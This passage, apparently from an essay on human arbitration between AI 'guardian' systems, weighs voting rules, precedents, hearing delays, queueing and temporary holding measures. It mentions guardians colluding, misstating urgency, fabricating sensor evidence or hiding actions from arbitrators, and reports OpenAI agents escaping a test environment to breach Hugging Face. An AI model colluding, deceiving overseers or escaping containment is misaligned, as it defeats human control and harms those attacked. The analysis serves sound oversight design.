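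The office wouldn't need all the guardians' raw data. For American intelligence, the Commission proposed reports that separate the information from the methods used to obtain it, databases that other agencies could search, and an audit trail for requests for more detail. A disease guardian could likewise report that a chlorine delivery to a town is a week late without handing over all its records on the supplier. These reports would have to include weak signals, since a system that shares only confident alarms would have missed the attack on the town's water.

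### What each side tells the arbitrators

Once a case is open, the arbitrators need the best evidence on both sides. They could ask a neutral investigator to collect it, or let each guardian argue for its own remedy. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic argument for using partisans.

In their model, a decision-maker chooses between two opposing proposals and the status quo. She adopts a proposal if she gets evidence for it alone, and keeps the status quo if she gets evidence for both or neither. She can't observe how much effort investigators put into searching for evidence, so she can pay them only according to the decision she makes.

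This creates a problem for a neutral investigator. Once she has evidence for one proposal, evidence for the other would cancel it out and leave the decision as if she had done no work. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each search takes one unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time, and the investigator gets a bonus only if the decision departs from the status quo. Searching one side gives her a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching both raises it only to 42%, because sometimes she finds evidence on both sides. She therefore needs a bonus of about 8.3 units to make the second search worthwhile, which makes her expected pay 3.5 units for two units of effort.

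Now suppose two advocates each get a bonus only if their own side wins. If both search, each wins 21% of the time. A bonus of about 4.8 units is enough to make the search worth the effort, and their combined expected pay is two units, exactly the cost of the work. If searches succeed at least half the time, a second search doesn't raise the neutral investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus of this kind will make her look at both sides.

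A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the analysis to contracts that pay for the information provided as well as for the decision. It also finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents, especially when the partisans argue for opposing sides.

In the hospital case, the network guardian would look for signs that the intruder is approaching the laboratories. The disease guardian would look for evidence that losing the reports would lead to deaths, and would have a reason to check whether the intruder is moving as fast as the network guardian claims. The arbitrators would probably hear about more weaknesses in each plan than a single investigator would report.

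But the model leaves out much of what makes guardians difficult. It solves the problem of getting people to work hard, and an AI may be able to search for evidence on both sides with very little effort. The arbitrators need guardians to be honest. Developers who rewarded a guardian for winning hearings might train it to be persuasive, which is dangerous if its case is bad.

The model also assumes that advocates can't invent evidence. A guardian may control the sensors that produced its evidence, and the other guardian may have no way to check them. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that when both sides know all the facts, competition between them can bring out everything relevant, even if each hides what hurts its case. But guardians with separate mandates don't have the same facts. Hyun Song Shin's work from 1998 suggests that putting the burden of proof on the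 better-informed side would partly remedy this. The network guardian knows most about the intruder, so it would have to show that the laboratories are in danger, and the arbitrators could count missing logs against it. The arbitrators would also need technicians who can read the guardian's logs directly.

Another weakness is that keeping the status quo favors one side in an emergency. In the model, equally strong cases on both sides leave things as they are. In the hospital case, that would let the intruder keep spreading, so a tie would in effect be a decision for the disease guardian.

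Some interests may also have no advocate. Neither guardian is responsible for protecting patients already in the wards, and nobody represents the wheat farmers. The body could appoint a person to argue for these groups. Two guardians built on the same model might also secretly agree on an account that suits them both. Even if they argue sincerely, the arbitrators may not be able to tell which is right, a problem that experiments with debating AIs have begun to measure.

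### How many votes it takes to act

After the hearing, the members vote. Suppose there are five members, each recognises 80% of real threats and 80% of false alarms, and their errors are independent. A majority would then act on 94% of real threats and 6% of false alarms. If the vote had to be unanimous, the body would almost never act on a false alarm, but it would ignore two-thirds of real threats. If one vote were enough, it would act on nearly every real threat, but also on two-thirds of false alarms.

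Which rule is best depends on what the mistakes cost. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked this out for organisations that accept or reject projects. Applied to threats, their central quantity is a ratio:

(chance of a false alarm × cost of acting on one) ÷ (chance of a real threat × benefit of acting on one)

Majority rule is best when the ratio is 1 and members are equally prone to both kinds of error. A higher ratio requires more votes. The formula gives these ranges for the five members here.

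| Votes needed | Acts on real threats | Acts on false alarms | Best when the ratio is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% | 1/1,024 to 1/64 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26% | 1/64 to 1/4 |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 1/4 to 4 |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% | 4 to 64 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 64 to 1,024 |

Below this range the body should act without bothering to vote, and above it the body should never act.

Suppose that, before the hearing in the hospital case, the intruder has an even chance of reaching the laboratories today. If disconnecting the hospitals needlessly would do as much harm as a justified disconnection would prevent, the ratio is 1 and three votes should be enough. If the outbreak is so serious that a needless disconnection would do six times as much harm, the ratio is 6 and the body should require four. The founders could write this into the rules by requiring three votes to disconnect a hospital for a day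 and four to disconnect it for a month.

The quality of referrals matters as much as the voting rule. If the body considers threats that have only a 2% chance of being real, even a majority of these fairly competent members will be wrong about three-quarters of the time when they vote to act. If the pooled evidence has already raised the chance to 89%, more than 99% of their decisions to act will be right. Both figures assume that the members learn something new at the hearing. If they only review the same three signals, the calculation counts that evidence twice.

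Sah and Stiglitz also compared committees with two other arrangements. One is a hierarchy, in which each level reviews only what the level below has approved, so a proposal needs approval at every level. This saves work on bad proposals. With five levels of reviewers as accurate as the committee members described above, a false alarm would get 1.25 reviews on average, compared with five in a committee. But a hierarchy would miss as many real threats as a committee that required unanimity, and approval would take longer because the reviews happen one after another.

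In a polyarchy, any one unit can approve a proposal. Guardians that may each act without permission are a polyarchy. They would catch many real threats but also carry out many mistaken remedies, so setting up an arbitration body means accepting more missed threats in return for fewer false alarms. That isn't always a good trade. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions under which polyarchies do better than hierarchies were the more plausible ones. But they were writing about economic projects, and a bad investment usually does less damage than needlessly shutting down a region's hospitals.

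The figures in the table are optimistic because they assume that members make errors independently. Members who all rely on the same AI briefing may be wrong together, in which case five votes may be little more reliable than one. The model also limits members to a yes or no vote, whereas real arbitrators can discuss the evidence, which may correct some errors and spread others.

The more basic limitation is that Sah and Stiglitz assume the members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. But some of the disagreement over the hospitals is about values, where an 80% chance of being right has no clear meaning.

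The voting method can then decide the outcome. Suppose two members prefer to disconnect every hospital, two prefer to leave them all connected, and one prefers to keep only a laboratory line open. The first four all rank the laboratory line second. If each member votes once for a favourite, the laboratory line comes last with one vote. If the members vote on the options in pairs, it beats each of the others by three votes to two. The founders should choose a method before the first case, so that the chair can't determine the result by picking one later.

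### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US government agencies sometimes discover software flaws that the maker doesn't know about. They can tell the maker, who can then protect everyone who uses the software, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying or law enforcement. A government committee regularly makes this choice between two kinds of security through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the interests that different agencies have at stake.

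The White House published the VEP's charter in November 2017. Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* attributes the release partly to allegations that major cyberattacks had exploited flaws the government had kept secret. Ten departments and agencies have representatives on the Equities Review Board: the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, plus the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA provides the secretariat.

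A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency submits the flaw and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
2. Any agency with an interest in the matter has five business days to agree or object.
3. If there is an objection, the agencies have seven business days to look for a consensus.
4. If they fail, the board considers the options and votes if it can't agree.
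5. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the result, which sends the dispute up to the National Security Council.

The board has to consider four groups of interests: defence against attack, the flaw's value for intelligence and policing, the effect on business, and relations with other countries. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year until the government discloses the flaw or the public finds out about it some other way.

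An arbitration body could copy much of this. Agencies have to state a position by a fixed date, so none can block a decision by staying silent. Most cases can end in agreement without a vote, and the annual review keeps a secret from lasting indefinitely just because nobody thinks to reconsider it. The deadlines would have to be far shorter for a hospital under attack.

The criticisms are just as relevant. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* notes that the private sector has no seat on the board, even though companies write the software and their customers bear much of the risk. In FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), Andi Wilson, a policy analyst at the think tank New America, welcomed the charter's transparency but was concerned that it relied on executive action without Congress. A later president can change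 a process based on executive policy more easily than one set in law.

The NSA's role is also awkward, because it runs the secretariat and uses secret flaws to gather intelligence. This is like letting the network guardian prepare the papers for a hearing about its own plan. The charter also lets agencies keep some flaws out of the process, including those covered by agreements with foreign governments or private partners. Outsiders can't easily tell how many flaws this exception covers. If guardians could exempt actions in the same way, they might keep the most controversial ones from the arbitrators.

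### A French court for disputes about jurisdiction

The VEP assumes that the board has authority over the question and only has to choose an answer. France's Tribunal des conflits handles cases in which it is unclear who has authority. French administrative courts hear most disputes with the state, ordinary courts hear most others, and the Tribunal decides which system a case belongs to. Each system's highest court supplies half of the Tribunal's members, so neither side can outvote the other.

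A positive conflict arises when an ordinary court is hearing a case that the prefect, the government's local representative, believes belongs to the administrative courts. In a negative conflict, courts in both systems say the case isn't theirs, which could leave someone with no court to go to. The Tribunal then names the system that must hear the case. A negative conflict closely resembles a gap between guardians, and an arbitration body could resolve the wheat fungus case in the same way, by giving the disease guardian temporary authority to track the fungus.

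Equal membership can lead to deadlock. Until a reform in 2015, the justice minister could chair the Tribunal and break a tie, even though the disputes often involved the government. The Tribunal now adds more judges from both sides if it can't reach a majority. An arbitration body with equal numbers of disease and network specialists would need a similar rule, or an odd number of members.

The Tribunal normally decides only who hears the case. Since 1932 it has also been able to decide the dispute itself when the two systems have issued contradictory rulings that together deny someone justice. Arbitrators of guardians would need this power much more often, because in conflicts such as the hospital case they would have to decide which remedy should give way.

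### Orders and precedents

The body needs more options than yes or no. It could let one guardian proceed and tell the other to stand aside, require a modified plan, assign a gap in coverage to a guardian for a limited time, demand more evidence, or reject the referral. Each order should state who must do what, when it expires and what would justify ending it early. Otherwise, the guardians would have a good deal of room to interpret it in their own favour.

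In the hospital case, the members might compare the three options in pairs and choose the laboratory line. Suppose technicians have found the intruder on the laboratory servers of two of the eleven hospitals. The order could then read roughly as follows:

- The network guardian disconnects all eleven hospitals for 48 hours, but leaves a restricted laboratory line open at the nine whose servers are clean.
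- The two other hospitals telephone their results to the disease guardian's human staff.
- Every hospital gets one hour's warning, so that nurses can print treatment records.
- If the intruder appears on a laboratory line, the network guardian may cut that line at once and must tell the arbitrators.
- The order lapses after 48 hours unless the body renews it.

The person the body appointed to speak for the patients asked for the hour's warning, which neither guardian had requested. The warning also gives the intruder another hour, so the members would have to explain why they still thought it worthwhile.

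The arbitrators' written reasons turn a ruling into a precedent, a past decision that guides later cases with similar facts. The Tribunal des conflits set a famous precedent in 1873, after a wagon from a state tobacco factory injured a girl named Agnès Blanco. It ruled that her father's claim belonged to the administrative courts and that special rules, different from those between private individuals, governed the state's liability. The ruling became a foundation of French administrative law.

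The hospital ruling might establish that a network guardian must keep a laboratory line open if an outbreak is growing quickly and technicians can isolate the line. In the next such case, the guardians could follow that rule without waiting for a hearing, then report what they had done. If the outbreak were nearly over, or technicians couldn't isolate the line, the precedent wouldn't apply and the guardians would have to refer the case.

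Precedents would gradually form something like the fixed order of priority that arbitration was supposed to improve on, though one built from real cases and their exceptions. They would have some of the same weaknesses. For example, a guardian might describe an outbreak as "growing quickly" just to win. The arbitrators could discourage this by defining such terms with numbers that outsiders can check, and by auditing some of the cases that guardians settle themselves. Old rulings may also become dangerous as technology changes, so each precedent should probably expire after a few years unless the members confirm it.

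Publishing the reasons may help attackers, because an intruder can learn where to look from a ruling that explains how the laboratory lines work. The body could publish its reasoning and keep the technical details secret, but the people affected would then have less information with which to challenge the decision. A legislature could appoint a few people with security clearance to read the full rulings, and it would need the power to overrule a precedent by rewriting the guardians' mandates.

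## Whether human deliberation is too slow

A ruling is useless if it comes after the damage, however good the hearing was. The objection that people deliberate too slowly to coordinate guardians can be put as a time budget, which a case must meet if the ruling is to matter:

detection + referral + queueing + decision + execution < time until irreversible harm

The time available to respond is counted from the start of the threat. In the hospital case, suppose an intruder needs six hours to reach the laboratory servers and start deleting results. The network guardian takes 90 minutes to detect the intruder and ten minutes to refer the case. The arbitrators are busy for two hours, then spend an hour on the hearing, and technicians need 20 minutes to carry out the order. The total is five hours, which leaves an hour to spare. If the arbitrators were busy for four hours, the technicians would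 finish an hour too late, even though the hearing still took only an hour.

The hearing, which is usually what critics have in mind when they call human deliberation too slow, takes up only a fifth of the time here. Halving the time it takes to detect the intruder would save more time than halving the hearing.

### What a delay costs

Worms, epidemics and some other threats grow by copying themselves, so the cost of waiting depends on how quickly they double. If a threat doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours gives it time for *t/d* doublings:

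harm after the delay = harm without the delay × 2^(t/d)

An hour's delay multiplies the harm by 64 if the threat doubles every ten minutes, but by only about 1.01 if it doubles every three days.

| Doubling time | Delay of 10 minutes | Delay of 1 hour | Delay of 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | × 2 | × 64 | everything within reach |
| 37 minutes | × 1.2 | × 3.1 | everything within reach |
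| 1 day | × 1.005 | × 1.03 | × 2 |
| 3 days | × 1.002 | × 1.01 | × 1.26 |

The founders can also use the formula to work out how long a hearing may last. If they would accept 10% more harm in return for a better decision, the delay can be about 14% of the doubling time, or roughly 80 seconds for the fastest threat in the table and ten hours for the slowest.

These figures assume that growth is steady, that harm is proportional to the size of the threat, and that the remedy works equally well whenever it comes. Real threats run out of targets. An intruder that starts in one of eleven hospitals and doubles its reach every ten minutes will be in all of them after about 35 minutes, so the harm never reaches 64 times the original, but by then the arbitrators have no hospitals left to protect. Other threats have a deadline instead of a growth rate. A missile does no damage until it lands, so a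 delay does no harm for most of its flight, but after that it is too late to prevent the damage.

Two guardians in conflict may be dealing with threats that grow at very different rates. If the intruder doubles its reach every ten minutes and the outbreak doubles every three days, an hour without laboratory reports would probably do little harm, while an intruder left loose for that hour could reach every hospital. Cutting off the reports therefore seems the safer mistake for the first hour, but the arbitrators would still have to decide what to do for the rest of the week.

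### How fast threats and people have moved

The standard example of a threat too fast for people is Slammer, a worm that began spreading on 25 January 2003. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their companion report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives an early doubling time of 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000, about the number the researchers counted, in under two and a half minutes, but the worm slowed down as its own traffic clogged the networks. It carried no destructive code, but the traffic disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

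Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms would have to be automatic. They also noted that Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a network port that little else needed. If it had used the port for web traffic, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm. An arbitration body would exist to settle such conflicts between stopping a worm and keeping a service running, but it would not have had time to settle this one before the worm spread.

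Some worms spread more slowly. Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, doubled every 37 minutes. It would have tripled during an hour-long hearing, but there would still have been machines left to protect.

Power failures can be faster still. On 28 April 2025, a cascade lasting about 90 seconds cut off all electricity in Spain and Portugal, according to Digital Substation's summary of the final report by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that ENTSO-E concluded there was very little time to act because the root causes developed within seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

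The North American blackout of August 2003 began more slowly, after high-voltage lines touched trees in Ohio. Investigators judged that the trouble remained manageable for about three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Cutting electricity use around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider failure. The cascade began at 4:06 pm and spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada within seven minutes. A council with authority to order the cut would have had hours to decide before the cascade began, but no time to deliberate afterwards.

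A land-based nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine takes less. Once officers have checked the warning and briefed the president, the president has perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond. Governments have still kept people in charge of the decision to launch, because a mistaken launch is irreversible.

The opposite problem occurs in public health, where a threat can leave time for deliberation and the responsible body can use a lot of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but split over whether COVID-19 was an international emergency. It met again on 30 January, and the director-general declared the emergency that day. Cases that double every three days multiply about fivefold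 in a week if nobody acts, so even a slow threat can grow faster than a committee can respond. The effect of the WHO's week can't be read from that figure, because governments could act without a declaration and some did.

#### Software flaws

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's security consultants, estimates that in 2025 attackers exploited software flaws on average seven days before a fix was available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the 2018 average at 63 days after a fix.

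VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counts 495 flaws added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used about 23% of them on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*), and VulnCheck found that 148 of the 495 took more than a year. The Zero Day Clock, an online tracker, gives much shorter times, with a median of four hours for 2024 (Resilient Cyber, *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking*) and a mean of just over a day for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*).

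The figures probably differ partly because the sources count different things. VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit, which raises its median, while a few flaws exploited long before publication can pull an average below zero. The spread matters more to an arbitration body than any one average. The body would have no time to consider roughly a quarter of VulnCheck's flaws before attackers used them, but more than a month to consider most of the others.

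Intrusions vary just as much in speed once they have started. Kutscher reports that criminals who break into a network now hand access to a second group, often one that deploys ransomware, in a median of 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. But intruders overall went undetected for a median of 14 days, and spies for a median of 122. Another day of deliberation adds little to four months of spying, provided the spy doesn't find out about the hearing.

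#### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, shows how much of the time budget can go on steps other than deciding:

- **9 July:** An agent tried to break out of its test environment at OpenAI around this date, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, counts this as the start of the attack.
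- **11–13 July:** The intrusion at Hugging Face took place.
- **16 July:** The company published Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who was responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its own models, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

The public attribution came eight days after the intrusion ended. Even arbitrators who could rule in a minute would have been too late if they first needed to know whose agents to restrain. Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, so a body that could issue orders on the victim's evidence alone would have been better placed to act in time.

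The table compares these cases and also includes the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose deadlines allow up to 13 business days before the board takes up a dispute.

| Case | Speed of the threat | Speed of the human response |
|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 90 seconds | 12 to 16 hours to restore power |
| Slammer, 2003 | Over 90% of vulnerable machines in 10 minutes | Blocking within an hour, after nearly all the infections |
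| Missile attack | About 30 minutes, or less from a submarine | Perhaps 10 minutes for the decision |
| North American blackout, 2003 | 3.5 manageable hours, then 7 minutes | No cut in demand large enough to stop it |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | 3 days | Disclosure 3 days after the end, public attribution 8 days after |
| Software flaws, first half of 2026 | 23% exploited by publication day; median 80 days | Up to 13 business days before the US board takes up a dispute |
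| COVID-19, 2020 | Weeks | 30 days from first reports to declaration |

### Waiting for a hearing

A short hearing doesn't help a case that the arbitrators haven't reached yet. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough idea of the delay. In the simplest model, a single panel hears one case at a time, in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another. Hearings vary in length, with many short ones and a few very long ones (an exponential distribution). Nobody withdraws a case, and the rates stay the same for long enough that the queue settles down. Then:

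average days per case = 1 ÷ (cases the panel can decide per day − cases arriving per day)

If the panel can decide ten cases a day and eight arrive, the average case takes half a day from referral to ruling. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two days, although the panel has only 19% more work and each hearing still averages a tenth of a day. At 9.9 the delay is ten days, and at ten or more the queue grows without limit. A panel whose members are always busy will therefore be slow, though it may look efficient. Emergency bodies need spare capacity, which is hard to defend when budgets are set.

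There are several ways to shorten the wait. The figures here count a day as 24 hours, with the arbitrators working in shifts, and start from the overloaded panel with 9.5 cases a day:

- **A second panel.** Two panels that share one queue bring the average down from two days to about three hours.
- **Priority.** Suppose one case a day is urgent and the panel interrupts other hearings for it. Urgent cases then take less than three hours, while the rest take 2.2 days instead of two.
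- **Precedents.** If the guardians can settle a fifth of the cases by following earlier rulings, the average falls to ten hours.

Giving urgent cases priority works only if few cases qualify. A guardian might exaggerate the urgency of its case to get an early hearing, and if every case counts as urgent, the panel ends up hearing them in order of arrival. Someone other than the guardian therefore has to estimate the doubling time, which also takes time. Two panels may also give conflicting orders.

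The model probably underestimates delays in emergencies, because real cases don't arrive independently. One large attack could produce disputes about hospitals, water and electricity in a single afternoon, so the queue would be longest when rulings were most urgent. Under the delay formula, if an outbreak doubles every three days, taking half a day from referral to ruling multiplies the harm by 1.12, and taking two days multiplies it by 1.59.

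### The case for taking people out of the loop

Several security executives now argue that people shouldn't approve each defensive action. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports that at the RSAC cybersecurity conference in March 2026, Google Cloud's chief operating officer called a human in the loop "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents. He said that attackers who break into one machine now move to others in under 30 seconds, down from more than ten minutes. Google Cloud has an interest in this argument because it sells automated defences, but the security chiefs of PayPal and Vodafone, which have large networks to protect, agreed with much of it.

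PayPal removes human approval only where its staff are certain that a pattern of activity is harmful. That may be sensible for blocking one fraudulent login. In the hospital case, though, the network guardian could identify the intruder with certainty and still be unable to determine whether disconnecting the hospitals would do more harm than good.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that relying on human decisions puts defenders at a competitive disadvantage. AI can cut the time needed to observe and interpret an attack almost to zero, but the defence still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. An attacker who lets software decide can then be orders of magnitude faster. The piece also warns that hurried review can add delay without adding safety. It calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones and contained effects from uncontained ones,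 rather than for full autonomy everywhere. By that standard, the large remedies that bring guardians into conflict should be among the last actions to automate.

In *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning essay published by the military communications association AFCEA, the technology journalist David Geer writes that a 20-minute wait for approval "is an eternity" against an autonomous attacker. He wants commanders to state their intent beforehand and let AI carry it out. In his example, commanders authorise an agent to keep core services running 99.9% of the time and to instantly isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement through the network.

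This would save 20 minutes in most cases, but Geer's example contains the problem arbitrators would have to solve. If the intruder is on a machine that runs a core service, the agent can't both isolate the machine and keep the service running. The commander's intent has to specify which comes first, and for how long. Like Dalrymple's specification, it helps only with conflicts that its writers foresaw.

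Critics of Drexler's open agency model, in which people choose among plans that AIs propose, raise a similar doubt. They want a safe AI to be able to defeat a hostile one, and a process that involves people at several steps looks too slow for that. One reply is that models trained to predict human preferences could evaluate the plans, so the whole process could run in real time. That would solve the speed problem by removing the human judgement that an arbitration body is supposed to provide.

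#### When everything speeds up

The objection becomes more serious if AI speeds up technological change in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of progress into a decade. Human institutions would then face important, hard-to-reverse decisions much faster than their designers expected.

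The paper describes a scenario in which the developments of the century from 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet submarine officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. His recollection is some evidence that people used the 13 days well.

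Faster technological progress causes trouble because human thought, conversation and institutional timetables don't speed up with it. If everything accelerated equally, only the dates would change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the mismatch to a century of technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but according to the paper, the speed of human brains and institutional schedules will probably still limit good decisions.

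This would affect an arbitration body's queue as well as its individual hearings. Suppose a panel that can decide ten cases a day now receives eight. If AI multiplies the number of new dangers by ten, 80 cases will arrive each day and the backlog will grow by 70 a day. The panel would then be too late even for threats that develop over weeks. More panels, more precedents and stricter limits on referrals would all help, but people would be deciding a shrinking share of the disputes.

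The acceleration would probably be uneven. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, progress is likely to be faster in fields that depend on reasoning and simulation, such as computer science, than in those that need slow experiments, such as drug development. Network threats may therefore speed up more than epidemics, because infections would still take days to incubate.

### Oversight outside the fast loop

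Drexler addressed a related worry in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that people would be too slow to control AI systems that improve AI technology. He argued that people can keep control without taking part in every step. They can participate directly, guide the process by setting its aims, or monitor its results, and they can guide and monitor from outside the core loop without slowing it down.

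A network guardian might block thousands of suspicious connections an hour without asking anyone, while people set the rules for blocking, check a sample of the results each week and tighten the rules when they find mistakes. The arbitration body would hear disputes about the rules, not about individual connections. If the rules kept blocking one clinic's reports to the disease guardian, for example, the body could take several days to resolve the dispute.

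Drexler's argument only partly applies to guardians. Basic research has little effect on the outside world until somebody applies it, so people can inspect the results first. Guardians act on the world directly, and Drexler warned that automating such applications raises different risks. If a guardian wrongly blocks one connection, the weekly check can correct the rule before the mistake does much damage, but the check comes too late to protect patients if the guardian wrongly disconnects eleven hospitals. Guidance outside the loop therefore suits actions that are frequent and individually small, while conflicts over rare, drastic remedies need a decision about the particular case.

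Fortunately, many of those conflicts would probably develop over days. The wheat fungus has to spread from field to field, and a decision to close a border to grain can usually wait for a hearing. In the attack on the town's water supply, a chlorine delivery is already a week late. In the hospital case, the intruder may spread within minutes, but the question of how long the hospitals should stay disconnected arises over the following days, as outbreak reports go missing and treatment in the wards becomes harder.

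Even the fastest events have slower decisions before and after them. The Iberian grid collapsed in 90 seconds, but over the next 12 to 16 hours somebody had to decide where to send power first. Guardians for disease, water and communications might each have a good claim to it. A researcher found the flaw that Slammer exploited in July 2002, about six months before the attack, and Microsoft issued a fix before the flaw became public. An arbitration body could have spent weeks deciding whether to make banks and emergency services install the fix, given the risk that it would break something.

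There are no guardians yet, so we can only guess how many of their disputes would be slow enough for people to settle. A slow dispute can also speed up with little warning, as the 2003 blackout did. The arbitrators would need to know roughly when that might happen and set their deadline well before it.

### Which threats are too fast

Human deliberation is fast enough for threats that take days or longer to do irreversible harm, such as most epidemics, crop diseases and long-running espionage. A competent body can hear both sides within a day at modest cost. It has to keep its queue short, though, because a large enough rise in the number of cases would make it too slow even for these threats. The WHO's experience also suggests that a committee may take weeks over a decision if nobody makes it decide sooner.

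When a threat unfolds over hours, the design of the body determines whether it can act in time. Code Red and the early stage of the 2003 blackout would have left time for a small panel already on duty, with technicians at hand and the main options prepared, but not for assembling nine members from different cities. When only minutes remain, as in a missile attack, one authorised person may be able to choose between prepared options, but there is no time for a hearing with advocates and a vote.

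Human deliberation is too slow to stop fast worms and grid cascades. No improvement in hearings will let people rule within 90 seconds, so even a correct decision would come after the harm. People can still decide beforehand what the guardians may do in such an emergency, and afterwards whether those actions should continue.

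## Temporary measures taken before a ruling

The usual reply to the speed objection is to decide beforehand what guardians may do and review what they did afterwards. A holding measure is a limited, reversible action that a guardian takes before the body rules. Ratification is the body's later decision to extend, change or end that measure. In the hospital case, the network guardian might disconnect the one hospital where it found the intruder, and the arbitrators would then decide what to do about the other ten.

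Disconnecting the hospital gives the arbitrators more time but doesn't make them work any faster, and the hospital's patients and staff bear the consequences.

### From trigger to expiry

The trigger is the condition under which a guardian may act without asking. It should be something outsiders can check afterwards, such as the same stolen password appearing in two hospitals within ten minutes. A vaguer trigger, such as "a serious threat", would let the guardian decide for itself whether it had been allowed to act. US stock exchanges use numerical triggers. They stop trading for 15 minutes when the market falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest of the day when it falls 20% (Sidley, *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*, 2020).

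People may change their behaviour around a published number. An intruder who knew the hospital trigger, for example, could avoid it by using a different password each time. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) describes a possible "magnet effect", in which trading becomes heavier and more volatile as a price nears its limit. Researchers disagree about how common this is. According to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015), studies found the effect on the Taiwanese and Korean stock markets, but a study of treasury bond futures found that prices tended to reverse instead.

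The next step is to list the permitted actions. Each should be reversible in practice, and the founders can test this by disconnecting a hospital in a drill and timing how long it takes to reconnect.

The limits on scope and duration set how many hospitals a guardian may disconnect, for how long and how often. Without a limit on repeats, a guardian could disconnect all eleven hospitals one at a time, or extend a one-hour measure to a full day by repeating it 24 times. The stock exchanges have such a limit, allowing a 15-minute halt only once a day at each level.

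As the guardian acts, it has to notify the arbitrators, the other guardians and the hospitals. The notice should include the evidence, the measure's end time and instructions for undoing it. The arbitrators then hear the case and decide whether to ratify the measure.

If the arbitrators do nothing, the measure expires. Automatic expiry puts the burden on whoever wants to continue the measure, but it can also end one that is still needed, only because the arbitrators were busy. If the panel in the earlier queueing example receives eight cases a day, a 24-hour measure would lapse before the ruling in about 14% of them. At 9.5 cases a day, it would lapse in 61%. The rules could let one arbitrator on duty grant a single short extension when the panel hasn't reached a case.

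### When the odds justify holding

Suppose that holding for *T* hours costs *c* per hour and prevents a loss *L* if the threat is real, where *L* is what remains after subtracting the cost of the hold. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the guardian prevents *L* with probability *p* and wastes *cT* with probability 1 − *p*. Holding is worthwhile when:

p × L > (1 − p) × cT

which is the same as:

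p > cT ÷ (L + cT)

If a hold loses 1 unit an hour for 24 hours and prevents a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 24 ÷ 1,024, or about 2.3%. At that probability, the guardian would hold needlessly about 42 times for each real threat. Those needless holds would lose about 1,000 units in total, as much as the one justified hold saves.

The threshold rises with the length of the hold:

| Length of hold | Probability needed |
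|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 24 hours | 2.3% |
| 1 week | 14% |
| 30 days | 42% |

A guardian can therefore act briefly on weak evidence, but the arbitrators should require much better evidence before extending the measure. The table assumes that every hold prevents the same loss, which is true only if each hold lasts long enough for technicians to remove the intruder or for the arbitrators to rule.

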